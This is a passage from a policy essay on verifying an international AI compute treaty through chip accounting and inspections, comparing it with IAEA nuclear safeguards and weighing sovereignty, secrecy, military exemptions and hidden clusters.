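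The earlier inspectors counted correctly, but in practice they checked only the material that Iraq had declared, which never included the secret programme. Inspections limited to declared data centres would have the same gap.

The IAEA responded by collecting much more information. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it also declare things like uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the present system as a mix of inspections, cameras, sampling, satellite images, public information and material accounts.

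An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the Natanz enrichment site in 2002, before inspectors went there, so this system gets slightly too much credit for uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment. The case still shows why inspectors need to follow up information from outside the official accounts.

For chips, a similar agreement could require declarations from memory makers, packaging plants, and every site with a large electricity connection. Inspectors would also need the right to visit undeclared buildings. Nuclear inspectors can use a cloth to pick up the microscopic uranium particles that enrichment leaves behind, sometimes long after the work has stopped. This method has no obvious equivalent for chips, because accelerators leave no such trace in a building that used to house them.

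### Sovereignty, secrecy and partial accounts

Few governments would happily let foreign inspectors enter any building with a large electricity supply. The inspectors' access would also be unequal if only some countries were allowed to own large clusters. Belfield expects critics to complain that his agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. He thinks large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent losing access to chips.

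China might see the agreement as another attempt to hold it back. Belfield replies that export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while the agreement would give it a way to regain access. This would persuade China only if it believes the United States would really sell it the chips.

A full declaration would also expose a country's computing capacity to its rivals. Baker and colleagues think ownership data is much less sensitive than data about use, because knowing where a cluster is doesn't reveal the models inside it. An enemy could use the declaration to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

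Military computing is harder to handle. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover it. If the treaty exempted military sites, a state could put as many chips as it liked there. One possible compromise is to count the chips at those sites without checking what they are used for. The balance would then include them, but the other side would have to accept that some might be training a banned model.

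Supporters of chip accounting can fairly say that even an incomplete account makes cheating harder. A state that could otherwise buy 100,000 H100s openly and run them in an ordinary data centre would have to keep the chips out of the account, hide a site that draws about 100 megawatts, keep the staff quiet and find replacements for broken chips. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that weaker checks can still be useful in combination.

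A secret cluster becomes more valuable when everyone else obeys the limit. A state that had given up its own large training runs would lose a lot if its rival had kept 100,000 chips hidden. Under a treaty that bans only clusters of that size, factory records, inspections and a search for large sites might provide enough reassurance. Under MIRI's threshold of 16 chips, a state would have to accept that its rival could hide thousands of illegal clusters within the count's margin of error. It would have to rely mainly on spies and whistleblowers to find them.
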